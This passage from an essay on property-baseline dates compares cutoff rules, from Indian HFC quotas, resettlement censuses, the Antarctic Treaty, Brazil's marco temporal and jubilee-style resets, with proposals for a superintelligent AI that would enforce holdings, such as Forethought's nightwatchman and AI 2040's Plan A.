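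The gas makers have an ordinary reason to build plants, because HFCs are expensive. SRF (2026) attributed its record results in January partly to firm world prices, driven by China's quotas. In Gujarat Fluorochemicals' *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), an analyst asked the company's head whether it was entering a new HFC market to get quota based on capacity. He said no and pointed to strong demand and restricted future supply. Executives would be unlikely to admit to padding a baseline, but the high prices are real. The gas makers' motives may not even be separable, since the freezes create the restricted supply that makes the plants attractive.

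How much quota a new plant earns also depends on whether India counts output or capacity, which the companies don't know. If India shares out its quota by output in 2024 to 2026, Navin Fluorine's new plant comes too late to matter much. Running at full capacity from 1 October 2026, it could add at most 3,750 tonnes to that year's output, or 1,250 to the three-year average. If capacity counts, the plant earns credit for all 15,000 tonnes. SRF (2025) insisted that the policy was clear and that anyone building large capacities had misunderstood it. SRF has a long production record, so it would gain from a rule based only on past output.

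The government has since given the builders some encouragement. In *Restriction for production of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) while granting environmental clearance* (2026), India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change bars new capacity after 31 December 2027 and promises a framework for production that takes account of the capacity operating on 1 January 2028. SRF's managers told investors that the memorandum did not mention quotas and that they expected a decision early in 2027, once the base-year figures were available.

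By then, further production will no longer be able to change the national limit, but companies may still be able to increase their shares of it. If capacity on 1 January 2028 counts, a company that has never made HFCs has another year to finish a plant, and its best move is to build one even if the quota would leave most of the plant idle.

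## Backdated, hidden and no-effect cutoffs

A gas company in India can still gain from building before 1 January 2028, because that date is public and still in the future. To remove the reward for hurrying, a designer can pick a date that has already passed, keep the date secret, or rule that nothing anyone does in the meantime will count.

### Control dates and taxes

When American fisheries managers start thinking about limiting who may fish, they often publish a control date to warn that anyone who enters the fishery later may not get the same rights as the boats already in it. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) set a control date of 11 February 2025 for boats that take paying anglers out for summer flounder, scup, black sea bass and bluefish. The regional council that manages these fish had asked for the date to discourage speculative entry while it considered new rules. The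 date had already passed when the agency invited comments, which were due by 24 September (NMFS, 2025).

The weakness is that the council does not have to use the date. As with the seabed filings of 2009, a small doubt can make a cheap claim worthwhile. If a permit will be worth $50,000 once entry is limited, and getting into the fishery costs $5,000, the date deters only people who think the council is at least 90 per cent likely to honour it. That gets harder to believe as the years pass, because the latecomers will have run honest businesses for some time and will have a fair complaint about losing them.

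Governments do something similar with taxes. On 19 September 1985 Australia's treasurer, Paul Keating, announced a capital gains tax on assets bought from the next day onwards, although parliament didn't pass the law until 1986. This left investors little time to buy shares under the old rules. In March 1988 the British chancellor, Nigel Lawson, gave more notice when he announced that from August unmarried people buying a home together could no longer each claim tax relief on the mortgage. The housing market was already booming, and buyers rushed to complete their purchases before August.

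When a tax applies from the day it is announced, people have to obey a law that hasn't been written yet, and Australian governments were sometimes slow to write it. In November 1988 the Australian Senate resolved that if a government took more than six months to publish a bill after announcing a tax change, the Senate would normally amend the bill so that it applied only from its publication or introduction. An AI's designers could copy this with a freeze that protected holdings as of the announcement, but whose date would lapse unless the full rules were published by a set day.

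### When the surveyors arrive

Suppose a new dam will flood a valley, and the developer will compensate the residents. Once outsiders hear of this, they have a reason to put up huts and plant fruit trees there. *ESS5* (2018), the World Bank's guidance for governments that borrow from it, deals with this through a census and a cutoff date.

Anyone who lives on the land or uses it at the cutoff is eligible for something, with or without a title. Owners get compensation for their land, while squatters with no recognisable claim to it get help with resettling. People who arrive later get nothing. Residents also get nothing for buildings or trees they add after the cutoff, unless they needed them to keep up their livelihood while waiting to move. The surveyors also have to look for people who are away, such as herders who use the valley for only part of the year.

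The cutoff works only if people know about it. The World Bank tells borrowers to publicise it repeatedly throughout the area, in local languages and not just in writing, and to post warnings that later settlers may face removal. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) treats a cutoff as valid only if the developer has communicated it properly, and warns that announcing it only in the official gazette invites complaints.

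Development banks set different cutoff dates. The Asian Development Bank's *ESS5 Key Highlights* (2026) puts the cutoff at the start of the census unless national law sets another date. The EBRD also defers to national law, but otherwise puts the cutoff at the end of the census. Surveying a large valley can take weeks, so under the EBRD's rule a family that sees surveyors in the next village has time to plant an orchard. A cutoff at the start removes that opportunity, but surveyors then have to work out which saplings were planted after the census began. Drone or satellite pictures, which the EBRD recommends as evidence, would help.

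Projects also stall. The EBRD describes three ways in which this can undo a cutoff:

- The developer paid people to leave, and they came back when nothing happened.
- The developer never fully cleared or secured the area.
- The surveyors counted only people with titles and never told the others about the date.

If people are living in the area many years after the cutoff, the EBRD usually wants a new census with a new date. It considers one year a good limit for a cutoff and three years the maximum. The World Bank also recommends a repeat census if more than about three years pass.

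These limits protect residents who obeyed the rules. They may have put off repairing their houses for years, and their children may have started households that appear in no census. According to the EBRD, long uncertainty can hurt families more than the move itself. But a cutoff that expires also gives squatters a reason to move in if they expect the project to stall. A freeze on borders would have the same problem if the AI's builders announced a date in 2030 and the AI still wasn't ready in 2040.

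### A date nobody knows

Suppose the builders of an AI announce that it will protect holdings as they stood on some day in the next W months. Every day in that window is equally likely, and they will reveal the day only when the window closes. A taking at time t counts if the cutoff falls after it, which has probability

1 − t/W.

With a twelve-month window, a seizure after eleven months has an 8 per cent chance of counting, so last-minute grabs are nearly worthless, but a seizure on the first day is almost certain to count. Choosing the day differently wouldn't fix this, because an earlier seizure always has at least as good a chance of counting as a later one.

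An early taker does have to hold on, though. Since nobody knows whether the cutoff has passed, the taker has to keep the land until the window closes. Let V be the value of the protected land, c the cost of seizing it and h the monthly cost of holding it. Seizing at month t brings an expected gain of

V(1 − t/W) − c − h(W − t).

With V = 100, c = 20, h = 5 and W = 12, the taker would attack on the last day and gain 80 if the date were public, but would do much worse if it were hidden.

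| Time of seizure | Chance that it counts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 100% | 20 |
| After 6 months | 50% | 0 |
| After 11 months | 8% | −17 |

Keeping the date secret removes three-quarters of the gain here, and would remove all of it if holding the land cost more than about 6.7 a month. A hidden date is therefore a decent defence against an army that can take a valley but would struggle to keep it. It does very little to deter someone from fencing empty land, because leaving a fence up costs almost nothing.

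A secret date can also leak. English merchants used to sell ships "by the candle", to whoever had bid last when an inch of candle burned out. In 1662 the diarist Samuel Pepys met a bidder who had noticed that the smoke sinks just before the flame dies, so he knew when to shout his bid. In the example above, learning the date would raise a taker's gain from 20 to about 80, so anyone who knew it would have very valuable information to sell.

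Even if nobody leaks the date, the losers may suspect that the builders chose it after seeing who had taken what. To address this, the builders could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the date at the start and reveal the date later, so that anyone could check that the two matched. They would have to mix a long random number into the fingerprint, because otherwise anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 365 days and see which one matched. A match would show that nobody had changed the date after the fingerprint was published, but someone could still have known the date before it was revealed.

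It would be better for the builders to let the window close and then pick the day by public lottery, because nobody can leak a date that hasn't been chosen yet. Polkadot, a blockchain network, began running auctions like this in 2021. Bidding stayed open for several days, and a random draw afterwards picked the moment at which the bids counted.

A lottery can still pick a bad day. If a valley changes hands three times during the window, it goes to whichever army happened to be there on the day drawn. Drawing a day from the years before the announcement avoids rewarding any new seizure. The purpose of the lottery is then to stop the builders from picking the year that suits their friends.

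### Antarctica

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* notes that some of the claims overlap, that other countries recognise none of them, and that the United States and Russia each maintain a "basis of claim".

Before 1959, the rival claimants in Antarctica tried to create evidence for their claims. In early 1939, German aircraft dropped metal markers stamped with swastikas over territory that Norway had just claimed. Britain set up bases during the Second World War, partly to answer Argentina, and for years afterwards British, Argentine and Chilean parties put up huts and signs on the Antarctic Peninsula and sometimes took down one another's. In February 1952, Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. Britain asked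 the International Court of Justice to settle the dispute in 1955, but Argentina and Chile wouldn't accept its jurisdiction. If courts award empty land to whoever has administered it, governments will set up post offices and other signs of administration there to strengthen their claims.

Scientific work offered a way out. Twelve countries did research in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, on the informal understanding that it wouldn't affect anyone's claim. The same twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, and it took effect in 1961.

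Under paragraph 1 of Article IV, a state that signs the treaty doesn't give up its claim or its basis for one, or accept anyone else's. Paragraph 2 is a no-effect clause. Nothing that happens while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one (United Nations, 1961).

"Denying" matters as much as "supporting". Norway could close its stations tomorrow without weakening its claim, whereas under Huber's second step in the Palmas case a state had to keep exercising authority. The clause is also stricter than a critical date, which still lets judges count the normal continuation of earlier acts. (Indonesia argued that its 1969 letters with Malaysia had much the same effect on two islands.)

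Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty contains no map and leaves open who owns the Antarctic Peninsula, which is why all twelve countries could sign it. An AI could treat other disputed places this way, protecting the people and buildings there without ruling on whose territory it is. But Antarctica has no native population, and the treaty bans military bases. In a disputed province with two million inhabitants, whichever government runs the police also collects the taxes and writes the schoolbooks. A no-effect clause would stop that government's legal claim from growing but leave it in control of the police, taxes and schoolbooks.

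Argentina and Chile have kept acting as though their presence in Antarctica could strengthen their territorial claims, even though both signed the Antarctic Treaty, and its Article IV rules this out. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where in January 1978 she gave birth to the first person known to have been born on the Antarctic mainland. Chile opened a village for families in 1984.

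New research stations are harder to interpret. China has five, three of them in the area Australia claims, and it opened the latest in 2024 in the area New Zealand claims. But a country may build a station to get or keep a vote. Countries that joined the treaty later can vote at its meetings only while they do substantial research in Antarctica, and the treaty gives setting up a station as an example. A government might also want a station in case the treaty collapsed and its rivals stopped honouring the clause. So a new station is weak evidence of a country's motives, and sending families is stronger evidence because they add very little to the science.

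The ban on enlarging claims is less clear at sea. When Australia filed for its continental shelf in 2004, it included the seabed off its Antarctic claim but asked the commission to leave that part aside for the time being. Australia can argue that the shelf comes with the land, so including it doesn't enlarge the claim, but a country that rejects the land claim won't be persuaded.

Other agreements have helped to keep the peace. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Antarctic Treaty* explains that later conventions on seals and marine life commit their own members to Article IV. A protocol signed in 1991 bans all mining-related activities, so for now nobody can mine the claimed land, in addition to being unable to strengthen a claim to it. It is hard to know how well the no-effect clause would have worked if companies had been pumping oil in Antarctica.

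### People who followed the rules

The main objection to backdating is that it punishes people who relied on the law as it stood. In December 1986 Jerry Carlton, the executor of an American estate, bought about $11.2 million of shares in the telephone company MCI and sold them two days later to the company's employee share plan. The estate lost about $631,000 on the shares, but under the law at the time, the sale entitled it to a deduction that cut its tax by some $2.5 million. A year later Congress closed this loophole and backdated the change to October 1986. The US Supreme Court upheld the change in 1994, partly because Congress had acted promptly and had backdated it by only a little over a year.

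The strength of this objection depends on what the new rule takes away. An army that seized a valley last spring can't complain that it expected to keep it. A family that bought a house there from the army, believing the papers were valid, has a better complaint. The ledger of voluntary transfers wouldn't help them, because the rightful owner never agreed to sell. Someone who fenced unclaimed land before anybody mentioned a freeze can object that they broke no rule.

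Refunding what these people spent would make a backdated rule much fairer. The refund should cover only what they spent before the announcement. Otherwise, anyone could join the rush afterward and get their money back if their claims failed.

Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, argued in 1986 that governments should generally not compensate people for losses from a change in the law, any more than for losses from a change in the market. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will bring in 130, unless the government finds that its product is dangerous and bans it, which has a 40 per cent chance of happening. The factory's expected income is 78, so nobody should build it. If the government promises to refund the 100 after a ban, the investor expects

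0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 100 = 118

and goes ahead. The promise leads investors to ignore the very danger that might cause the ban. Exempting existing factories would have a similar effect. By the same reasoning, people buying land with a doubtful history should allow for the chance that somebody will one day give it back.

This argument is strongest when people could have foreseen the change, the new rule is better than the old one, and the losers can spread their risks. A pension fund can hold shares in a thousand companies, but a farmer usually has one farm. If rulers can backdate rules whenever they like, people may also stop building useful things as well as harmful ones. The argument is a good reason not to compensate governments and speculators, but a weak reason to evict a family with nothing.

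### Expecting the next amnesty

Brazil's Forest Code requires landowners to keep part of their land as forest. In 2012 Congress rewrote it so that farmers who had illegally cleared protected forest before 22 July 2008 could escape their fines by joining a restoration scheme, and could keep farming much of the cleared land. Britaldo Soares-Filho and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2014 that the new code cut the area owners had to restore by 58 per cent, from 50 to 21 million hectares.

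The date was almost four years old when the law passed, so a farmer who cleared forest in 2011 gained nothing under it. The backdated cutoff was well designed on paper, but the law also showed farmers that Congress was willing to forgive past clearing. Someone clearing forest in 2013 could reasonably hope for another amnesty with a later date.

The rules on occupying public land gave that hope some basis. A 2009 law let people who had occupied federal land in the Amazon before December 2004 apply for title to it. In 2017 Congress moved the date to July 2008. In 2019 President Bolsonaro issued a decree that would have moved it to May 2014, but it lapsed when Congress didn't vote on it in time. Each date was fixed and already past, but together they work like a rolling baseline that lags by roughly five to nine years.

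Nobody can easily show how much forest loss this has caused. Yearly deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon nearly tripled between 2012 and 2021, but enforcement also weakened over that period, especially under Bolsonaro.

An AI might do better than a legislature here, because a legislature can always vote to change the date. If people believed that the AI would never move its date, they would have no reason to grab more in the hope of another amnesty. But the AI then couldn't correct a badly chosen date.

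### What a 1988 date leaves out

Another Brazilian date shows how hard that is. Brazil's constitution, which took effect on 5 October 1988, recognises Indigenous peoples' rights to the lands they traditionally occupy. Under a doctrine called *marco temporal* (time limit), they can claim only land they occupied or were already disputing on that day. *O julgamento do Marco Temporal das terras indígenas pelo Supremo Tribunal Federal* (Teles Júnior and Fernandez Osco, 2024) traces the date to a 2009 Supreme Court ruling that upheld one Indigenous territory, Raposa Serra do Sol, but set 1988 as the test for others.

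The date is far enough back that nobody could rush to beat it. Its supporters, who include a powerful farm lobby, say that landowners need to know which land is safe from claims. But Rainforest Foundation US, a campaign group, objects that the doctrine erases from the record the forced removals that took place under Brazil's military dictatorship of 1964 to 1985. A people driven off its land in 1970 would usually not have been there in 1988. It would probably not have been in court either, because until 1988 Brazilian law treated many Indigenous people as wards of the state, and it was difficult for them to sue on their own behalf.

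The Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in September 2023. Congress wrote it into a law, President Lula vetoed that part, and Congress overrode the veto. In December 2025 the court rejected the doctrine again. Courthouse News' *Brazil Supreme Court strikes down Indigenous land time-limit doctrine for second time* (2025) reports that Gilmar Mendes, the justice in charge of the case, reasoned that requiring proof of occupation on one day puts a disproportionate burden on communities driven out by force.

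The court also found that the government had missed the constitution's five-year deadline for marking out Indigenous lands, according to Mayer Brown's *Brazil’s Supreme Court Concludes Ruling on the Indigenous Time Limit Doctrine* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Brazil’s Supreme Court votes to affirm Indigenous land rights in defiance* (2025) reports that, according to Indigenous advocates, hundreds of communities were still waiting.

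The dispute continued in 2026. A constitutional amendment to restore the 1988 date, which the Senate had approved nine days before the December ruling, still needed the lower house's approval. The court's written judgment of 18 March struck down part of the 2023 law and kept the rest, according to a filing by CIMI (2026), a Catholic organisation that supports Indigenous peoples. Crítica's *STF julga recursos contra partes da decisão que anulou marco temporal* (2026) describes the appeals that opened on 7 August over matters such as consultation and compensation. Brasil de Fato's *STF suspende julgamento de recursos sobre o Marco Temporal após pedido de vista* (2026) reports that the court suspended them a week later, after a justice asked for more time.

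Much of the argument is now about the farmers. Under the December ruling, occupants who hold a valid title in good faith can claim payment for the land itself, and they may stay until the government has paid in full. This answers the objection that many families relied on titles they bought decades ago from people who seemed to own the land. But Renata Corrêa Vieira, an Indigenous rights lawyer quoted by Courthouse News, says that many titles are fraudulent and that the government doesn't have the money. The community has to wait until it pays. If the farmer or the government had to pay the community rent until the land changed hands, the delay would at least cost them money.

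## Scheduled resets of land and debt

Brazilians fight so hard over 1988 as the baseline date partly because the date chosen will permanently settle who owns the land. A reset, a scheduled return or redistribution of holdings, makes any one date matter less, because people who lose out get another chance and nobody can keep forever what they grabbed just before the date.

### What a time limit takes off the prize

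How much a reset calms a rush depends on how patient the rivals are. Suppose a valley yields the same income every year, and a party discounts future income at a rate r. Holding the valley for T years is worth this fraction of holding it forever:

1 − (1 + r)^(−T).

| Years until the reset | Discounting at 1% | Discounting at 5% | Discounting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 39% | 61% |
| 25 | 22% | 70% | 91% |
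| 50 | 39% | 91% | 99% |

A party that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year will fight nearly as hard to hold something for fifty years as to hold it forever. In the contest model, ten rivals spend a total of 90 on a permanent prize worth 100. A reset after fifty years cuts that total to 82 if they all discount at 5 per cent, and to 35 if they all discount at 1 per cent. The reset would have to come after about 14 years to halve the prize's value to rivals who discount at 5 per cent.

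A distant reset mainly discourages governments that want to hold a province for generations, and does little to deter a president who needs a victory before the next election. Even a patient government could still gain a lot by seizing land. If a valley earns 10 a year, fifty years of that income are worth 392 today to a government that discounts at 1 per cent a year, and 183 to one that discounts at 5 per cent.

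### The jubilee

The best-known scheduled reset is in Leviticus 25, a chapter of biblical law under which the Israelites return to their own property every fiftieth year. Anyone who sells a field before then is selling a number of harvests. In the US Catholic bishops' translation, the price must rise or fall with the number of years left.

If a field's crop is worth 10 a year and the jubilee is twenty years away, the field sells for 200. If the seller can afford to buy it back after five years, the price is 150, for the fifteen harvests the buyer gives up. Otherwise the buyer keeps the field until the jubilee and then hands it over, having received everything the price covered. This is much kinder than taking land without warning. The buyer in Leviticus doesn't have the grievance of a Brazilian farmer who paid full price for land and then loses it to an older claim.

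Houses in walled towns are exempt from the reset. The seller has one year to buy the house back, and after that the buyer owns it permanently. Bergsma explains in *The Year of Jubilee* that town property lacked farmland's sacred character and close tie to a family's identity. The exemption would also have given people somewhere to build things meant to last. An AI's designers could copy it for holdings that need long-term investment, though people who expected a reset would then move their wealth into exempt holdings.

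Even a repeating schedule needs a starting date. Bergsma (2003) notes in *The Jubilee* that Leviticus gives no starting point for the count, beyond a hint that the cycle begins when the Israelites enter the land.

Nobody knows whether the jubilee was ever practised. Kaplan (2019), in *Credibility of Liberty*, quotes scholars who called it an "artificial institution" and "a dead letter", and concludes that only new evidence could settle the matter. Hudson (1999), in *Proclaim Liberty Throughout the Land*, thinks it looks fairly practical when set beside what neighbouring kingdoms did. That makes the jubilee possible but doesn't show that it happened, so its design is useful to study but provides no evidence of whether such a design works.

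The jubilee gives nobody a reason to rush, because nothing anyone grabs in year 49 affects where the land goes in year 50. But it goes back to the same list every time, so it undoes later sales without correcting mistakes in the original division. In the biblical story, the Israelites had taken the land from the Canaanites, and no jubilee gave any of it back.

### Kings who cancelled debts

Mesopotamian kings did cancel debts, but not on a fixed schedule. *The Jubilee Law* describes edicts of the eighteenth century BC that cancelled taxes, suspended debts, freed slaves and returned fields to their owners. A new king might issue one to please his subjects, or an established king might do so when the economy seemed to need it.

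An unscheduled reset reduces the gain from grabbing land more than a scheduled one does. Suppose an edict has a 2 per cent chance of coming in any year, or once in fifty years on average. The formula for an insecure holding, R/(r + q), then makes the valley worth 71 per cent of its perpetual value at a 5 per cent discount rate, compared with 91 per cent under a fixed fifty-year schedule. At a 1 per cent discount rate, it is worth 33 per cent instead of 39. The difference comes from the chance that the edict arrives next year, which matters most to impatient people. The drawback is that the holder must worry every year about losing every wall and orchard.

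Lenders sometimes tried to evade the edicts by disguising loans as sales. An edict that the Babylonian king Ammi-saduqa issued in the seventeenth century BC voided these disguised loans but left ordinary trading loans alone.

### Hillel's way round the seventh year

A date that everyone knows can also discourage lending as it approaches. Deuteronomy, another book of biblical law, cancels debts every seventh year and warns people not to refuse a poor neighbour a loan because that year is near. According to the Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic law quoted in Sefaria's *Prosbul*, the sage Hillel saw that people had stopped lending and introduced a document called the prosbul so that they would lend again.

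The law didn't cancel debts that a creditor had already handed to a court for collection. To keep his loans collectible after the seventh year, a creditor could make a prosbul, a declaration before named judges that he would collect what people owed him whenever he wished. A note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sheviit 10.2* explains that this declaration took the place of delivering the loan documents to the court.

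Land sales could, at least on paper, continue up to the jubilee because the price of a field could fall as the date approached. Lending dried up before debts were cancelled because biblical law banned charging interest to a fellow Israelite. A lender could not charge more for a loan made a month before the cancellation, even though little of it was likely to be repaid.

Here the borrowers needed a way out of the reset as much as the lenders did, so the pressure against it didn't come only from rich holders. A reset won't last long if it makes people unwilling to deal with the group it should protect.

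### Strips of land in the Russian commune

Russian peasants certainly did redistribute their land. When the government abolished serfdom in 1861, it gave the peasants' land to communes, each roughly a village. Each household farmed scattered strips in its commune's open fields. In most of the country, the commune's assembly could order a repartition, or redivision of the strips, by a two-thirds vote.

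Vasilenok (2025), in *Traditional Institutions and the Limits to Land Titling Reforms in Russia*, used a local census of 1910–11 to study how 2,521 communes in Simbirsk province, on the Volga, divided land among households. About 42 per cent divided it by the number of males living in each household. Another 57 per cent used the number of taxable males, or "souls", that officials had counted in 1857–59. These communes could move a family's strips around but not change how much land it got, so their baseline was fixed and half a century old. About a third of all the communes had not redivided their land since 1861. Some communes elsewhere in Russia redivided theirs every three years.

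Castañeda Dower and Markevich (2013), in *Land Tenure and Productivity in Agriculture*, report that rich peasants, who had a lot to lose, lobbied against repartitions. In one village in Samara province, two factions of nearly equal size wanted different rules, and for the second year running neither could get the two-thirds majority it needed.

In 1906 the prime minister, Pyotr Stolypin, let households leave the system by claiming private title to their strips, which protected the land from every future repartition. By 1911, peasants in Simbirsk had titled 13 per cent of the plots in communes that divided land by the number of resident males, but 25 per cent in communes that still actively redivided it by the old count of souls. The gap suggests that many peasants valued a reset that kept up with the size of their families. A peasant from nearby Saratov said he preferred the commune because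 land passed from the dead to the newly born.

The most eager applicants for title were those who expected to lose land at the next repartition, along with widows, old people and migrants. Some peasants hurried home from as far away as San Francisco to claim a plot and sell it. Their neighbours sometimes took titles before others could, since each title left less land to share. The law tried to limit this by giving a household free title only to the land it would have received in a repartition that day, but it also let the household buy any surplus below the market price. If an AI's designers let parties opt out of a reset, they should expect those who would lose by it to leave first.

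### Did repartition hold Russia back?

Critics of the commune have traditionally argued that peasants won't improve a strip they may soon lose to repartition. The evidence for this is mixed. Castañeda Dower and Markevich compared provinces and found that farms became more productive when households swapped their scattered strips for a single block, but that gaining title alone was associated with lower productivity. If fear of repartition had been the main obstacle, title alone should have helped. Castañeda Dower and Markevich attribute the fall to the cost of leaving the commune and to workers moving away, but they concede that provincial figures can't establish the cause.

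Nafziger (2015), in *Communal property rights and land redistributions in Late Tsarist Russia*, found that communes redivided their land fairly rarely and usually at little cost. He found that in Moscow province these repartitions had more to do with sharing out taxes than with moving land to better farmers. He also sees only a weak link between repartition and productivity. Markevich and Zhuravskaya, by contrast, find that the land reform after the end of serfdom lowered productivity, and they blame the extra power it gave to communes that redivided land.

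The effect on migration is clearer. *Property rights, land liquidity, and internal migration* (Chernina, Castañeda Dower and Markevich, 2014) shows that Stolypin's land titles encouraged households to resettle in the Asian part of the empire by letting them sell their land to pay for the move.

### Fertiliser, migrants and early weddings in China

Chinese villages provide better data. After the government broke up collective farms in the early 1980s, villages kept ownership of the land and households farmed plots that village leaders could redivide. *To Reallocate or Not?* (Zhao 2015) found that 85 per cent of the 244 villages it studied had redivided their land by 2002, on average about twice each since 1980. Farmers rarely knew when the next redivision would come, so these resets resembled the Mesopotamian edicts more than the jubilee.

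Jacoby, Li and Rozelle (2002), in *Hazards of Expropriation*, tested whether the risk of reallocation discouraged farmers from investing in their land. They surveyed 727 farm households in two northern provinces in 1995, estimated each plot's risk, and compared the use of two kinds of fertiliser. Manure and rotted plants improve the soil for four or five years, while chemical fertiliser helps for one season. Where the risk was higher, farmers used less manure and rotted plants but about the same amount of chemical fertiliser. This suggests that the risk discouraged investment, since poverty or bad soil would probably have affected the use of both.

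The harm was real but small. Jacoby and colleagues calculated that guaranteeing a farmer's tenure for 15 or 30 years would raise the value of a typical plot by less than 1 per cent, because manure adds little to the harvest. But they left out wells, terraces and orchards, which were rarely private projects or didn't depend much on who held a particular plot. Their figure therefore shouldn't be applied to a harbour or a data centre.

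Leight (2013), in *Reallocating wealth?*, found a larger effect. A household that had been through a recent reallocation was about 5 percentage points less likely to lose its land in the next one, from a base of 56 per cent. It used more inputs and harvested more, by between 0.05 and 0.1 standard deviations, a large response to such a small change in risk.

The prospect of a reset also kept some people at home. In *Village Political Economy, Land Tenure Insecurity, and the Rural to Urban Migration*, Giles and Mu (2018) report that when villagers expected a reallocation the following year, the chance that one of them would leave the county for work fell by 2.4 percentage points, a drop of about 15 per cent from the usual share.

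In 2003 a new law banned nearly all reallocations. Zhao (2020), in *Land and labor allocation under communal tenure*, compared villages that had redivided land often with villages that hadn't, and estimated that the ban raised off-farm work by 7 per cent and income per person by 6.5 per cent. The ban also cut total farm output by 6 per cent and made villages much less equal. The fall in output suggests that resets can help production as well as threaten investment. Villages had few working markets for renting land or hiring labour, and redividing the land had moved it to families with enough workers to farm it.

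Leaders usually divided land by the number of people in each household, so families could prepare by timing weddings around the count. Leight describes households that held their sons' weddings early so that the brides would be counted, or delayed their daughters' weddings. Families often had time to do this. In the summer of 1999, a third of the villages that had decided to redivide their land under an August 1998 law still hadn't done so.

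### Thirty million renewals

China could redivide farmland when households' 30-year contracts expire, but it is extending the contracts instead. Lan (2026), in *Long-Term Certainty for Farming Families*, expects expiries to peak between 2026 and 2028. The government promised in 2017 to extend the contracts for another 30 years. Its March 2026 guideline rules out wholesale redistribution and allows only limited adjustments, according to a summary by Lexis China. 古 (2026), in *3000多万农户顺利签订二轮到期土地延包合同*, reports that more than 30 million households had signed extensions by late September.

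A couple who married after the last division, and whose village has no spare land, may therefore wait until the 2050s. Officials are to offer such families newly reclaimed land where they can, or else jobs or a share of the village's income. The policy is sensible for farmers who want to plan ahead, but it also shows the risk of relying on resets. No powerful landlord had to block this one, because most households already had land and wanted to keep it.

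If people expect this, the reset loses much of its effect in advance. Let s be the chance that somebody cancels it. A holding is then worth

1 − (1 − s)(1 + r)^(−T)

of a perpetual one. With an even chance of cancellation, a fifty-year holding is worth 70 per cent to the party that discounts at 1 per cent, up from 39. An AI could refuse to let holders cancel, but a badly designed reset would then be as hard to remove as a badly chosen date.

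### Which mistakes a reset can correct

Suppose an AI's baseline gives a stolen valley to the thief, and a reset returns it to the owner's family fifty years later. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the thief keeps 91 per cent of the valley's present value and the family recovers 9 per cent. At 1 per cent, the thief keeps 39 per cent and the family recovers 61 per cent. The family recovers only what the thief loses, so a reset that takes too little to deter the theft also returns too little to compensate today's owner.

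But someone who cares as much about the people living in the valley in 2200 as about those living there now would far prefer fifty bad years followed by a correction to a permanent mistake. This is the best argument for distant resets, though it has little to do with preventing a rush. It also supports suggestions to release the resources of space in stages.

A reset corrects only the wrongs its rule covers. A jubilee would return a valley to whoever was on the first list of owners, even if they had stolen it. A headcount would assign the valley by who lives there now, regardless of any theft. That is tolerable when the worst people would do to influence the count is marry early. With a province at stake, a government could move in settlers and drive other people out before the count.

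A safer version would reopen claims on the reset date without redistributing anything automatically. Judges would hear new evidence about who had the better right at the original baseline date, and nothing anyone had done since would affect the ruling. Holders who lost would be paid for improvements such as orchards and walls, as some Russian communes are said to have paid holders after a repartition, so they would have less reason to let the land run down. The family in the valley would still have to prove a fifty-year-old theft against a party that could afford better lawyers because it had been collecting the valley's income ever since.

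## What proposals for superintelligent enforcement say about the starting shares

In some plans for dividing up space, a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would guard holdings for millions of years. These plans describe in some detail what the AI should forbid, but give much less detail about who should own what on the day it starts.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a nightwatchman, a superintelligent AI strong enough to overpower anyone in the colony that the probe founds. The enforcer has to be there beforehand because, if someone conquers an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours may not hear about it for millions of years, and each would then rather leave the punishment to somebody else.

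The nightwatchman would enforce rules against taking other people's property, doing anything that might destroy the universe, and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It would audit the colonists' computers and probably their large factories, and no probe could leave the colony without a nightwatchman of its own. It would also enforce any rules against wasting energy in a race to reach new stars. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves.

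Forethought calls this a lock-in event. A code that forbids too much and is too hard to change could end moral progress. But if the code is too minimal or too easy to change, someone will get around it or rewrite it. The nightwatchmen would therefore accept updates from "legitimate authorities", for example when everyone votes for a new prohibition. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without a guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow code.

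The proposal protects property rights but gives no baseline date for them. The closest it comes is a technical deadline: a nightwatchman has to be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for space. If nobody chose another date, the AI would presumably protect whatever people held at the time of that launch.

The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose minimal state protects people from force, theft and fraud and does little else. On starting shares, Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are entitled to what they acquired justly or received from someone entitled to it, and that past injustices call for rectification. He didn't work out how to rectify them, but he allowed that doing so might require a larger state for a time. Forethought's proposal adopts the watchman but doesn't include a principle of rectification.

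### A ticket for everyone

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, says more about who gets what. The project's earlier and widely read *AI 2027* forecast a dangerous race to superintelligence. *AI 2040* recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips, and they delay superintelligence until 2040.

Plan A proposes an enforcer for Earth as well as ideas for space. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), governments hand the "sovereignty layer" to AIs around 2040, once they are confident that the AIs share human aims. Human leaders still make day-to-day policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The handover date therefore matters for governments too, because an AI that blocks coups helps whoever is in office, including an autocrat,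 unless its rules leave people some way to remove their rulers.

The authors moved their discussion of how to divide space to an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. According to readers who have discussed the two documents, everyone would receive a ticket they could sell, giving them a share of space worth on average about a ten-billionth of everything within reach. The supplement discusses making people wait before they sell, which its authors find somewhat paternalistic, and releasing 10 per cent of the resources at first, another 10 per cent after a century and another after a millennium. The epilogue mentions setting aside 10 per cent for people who behaved altruistically.

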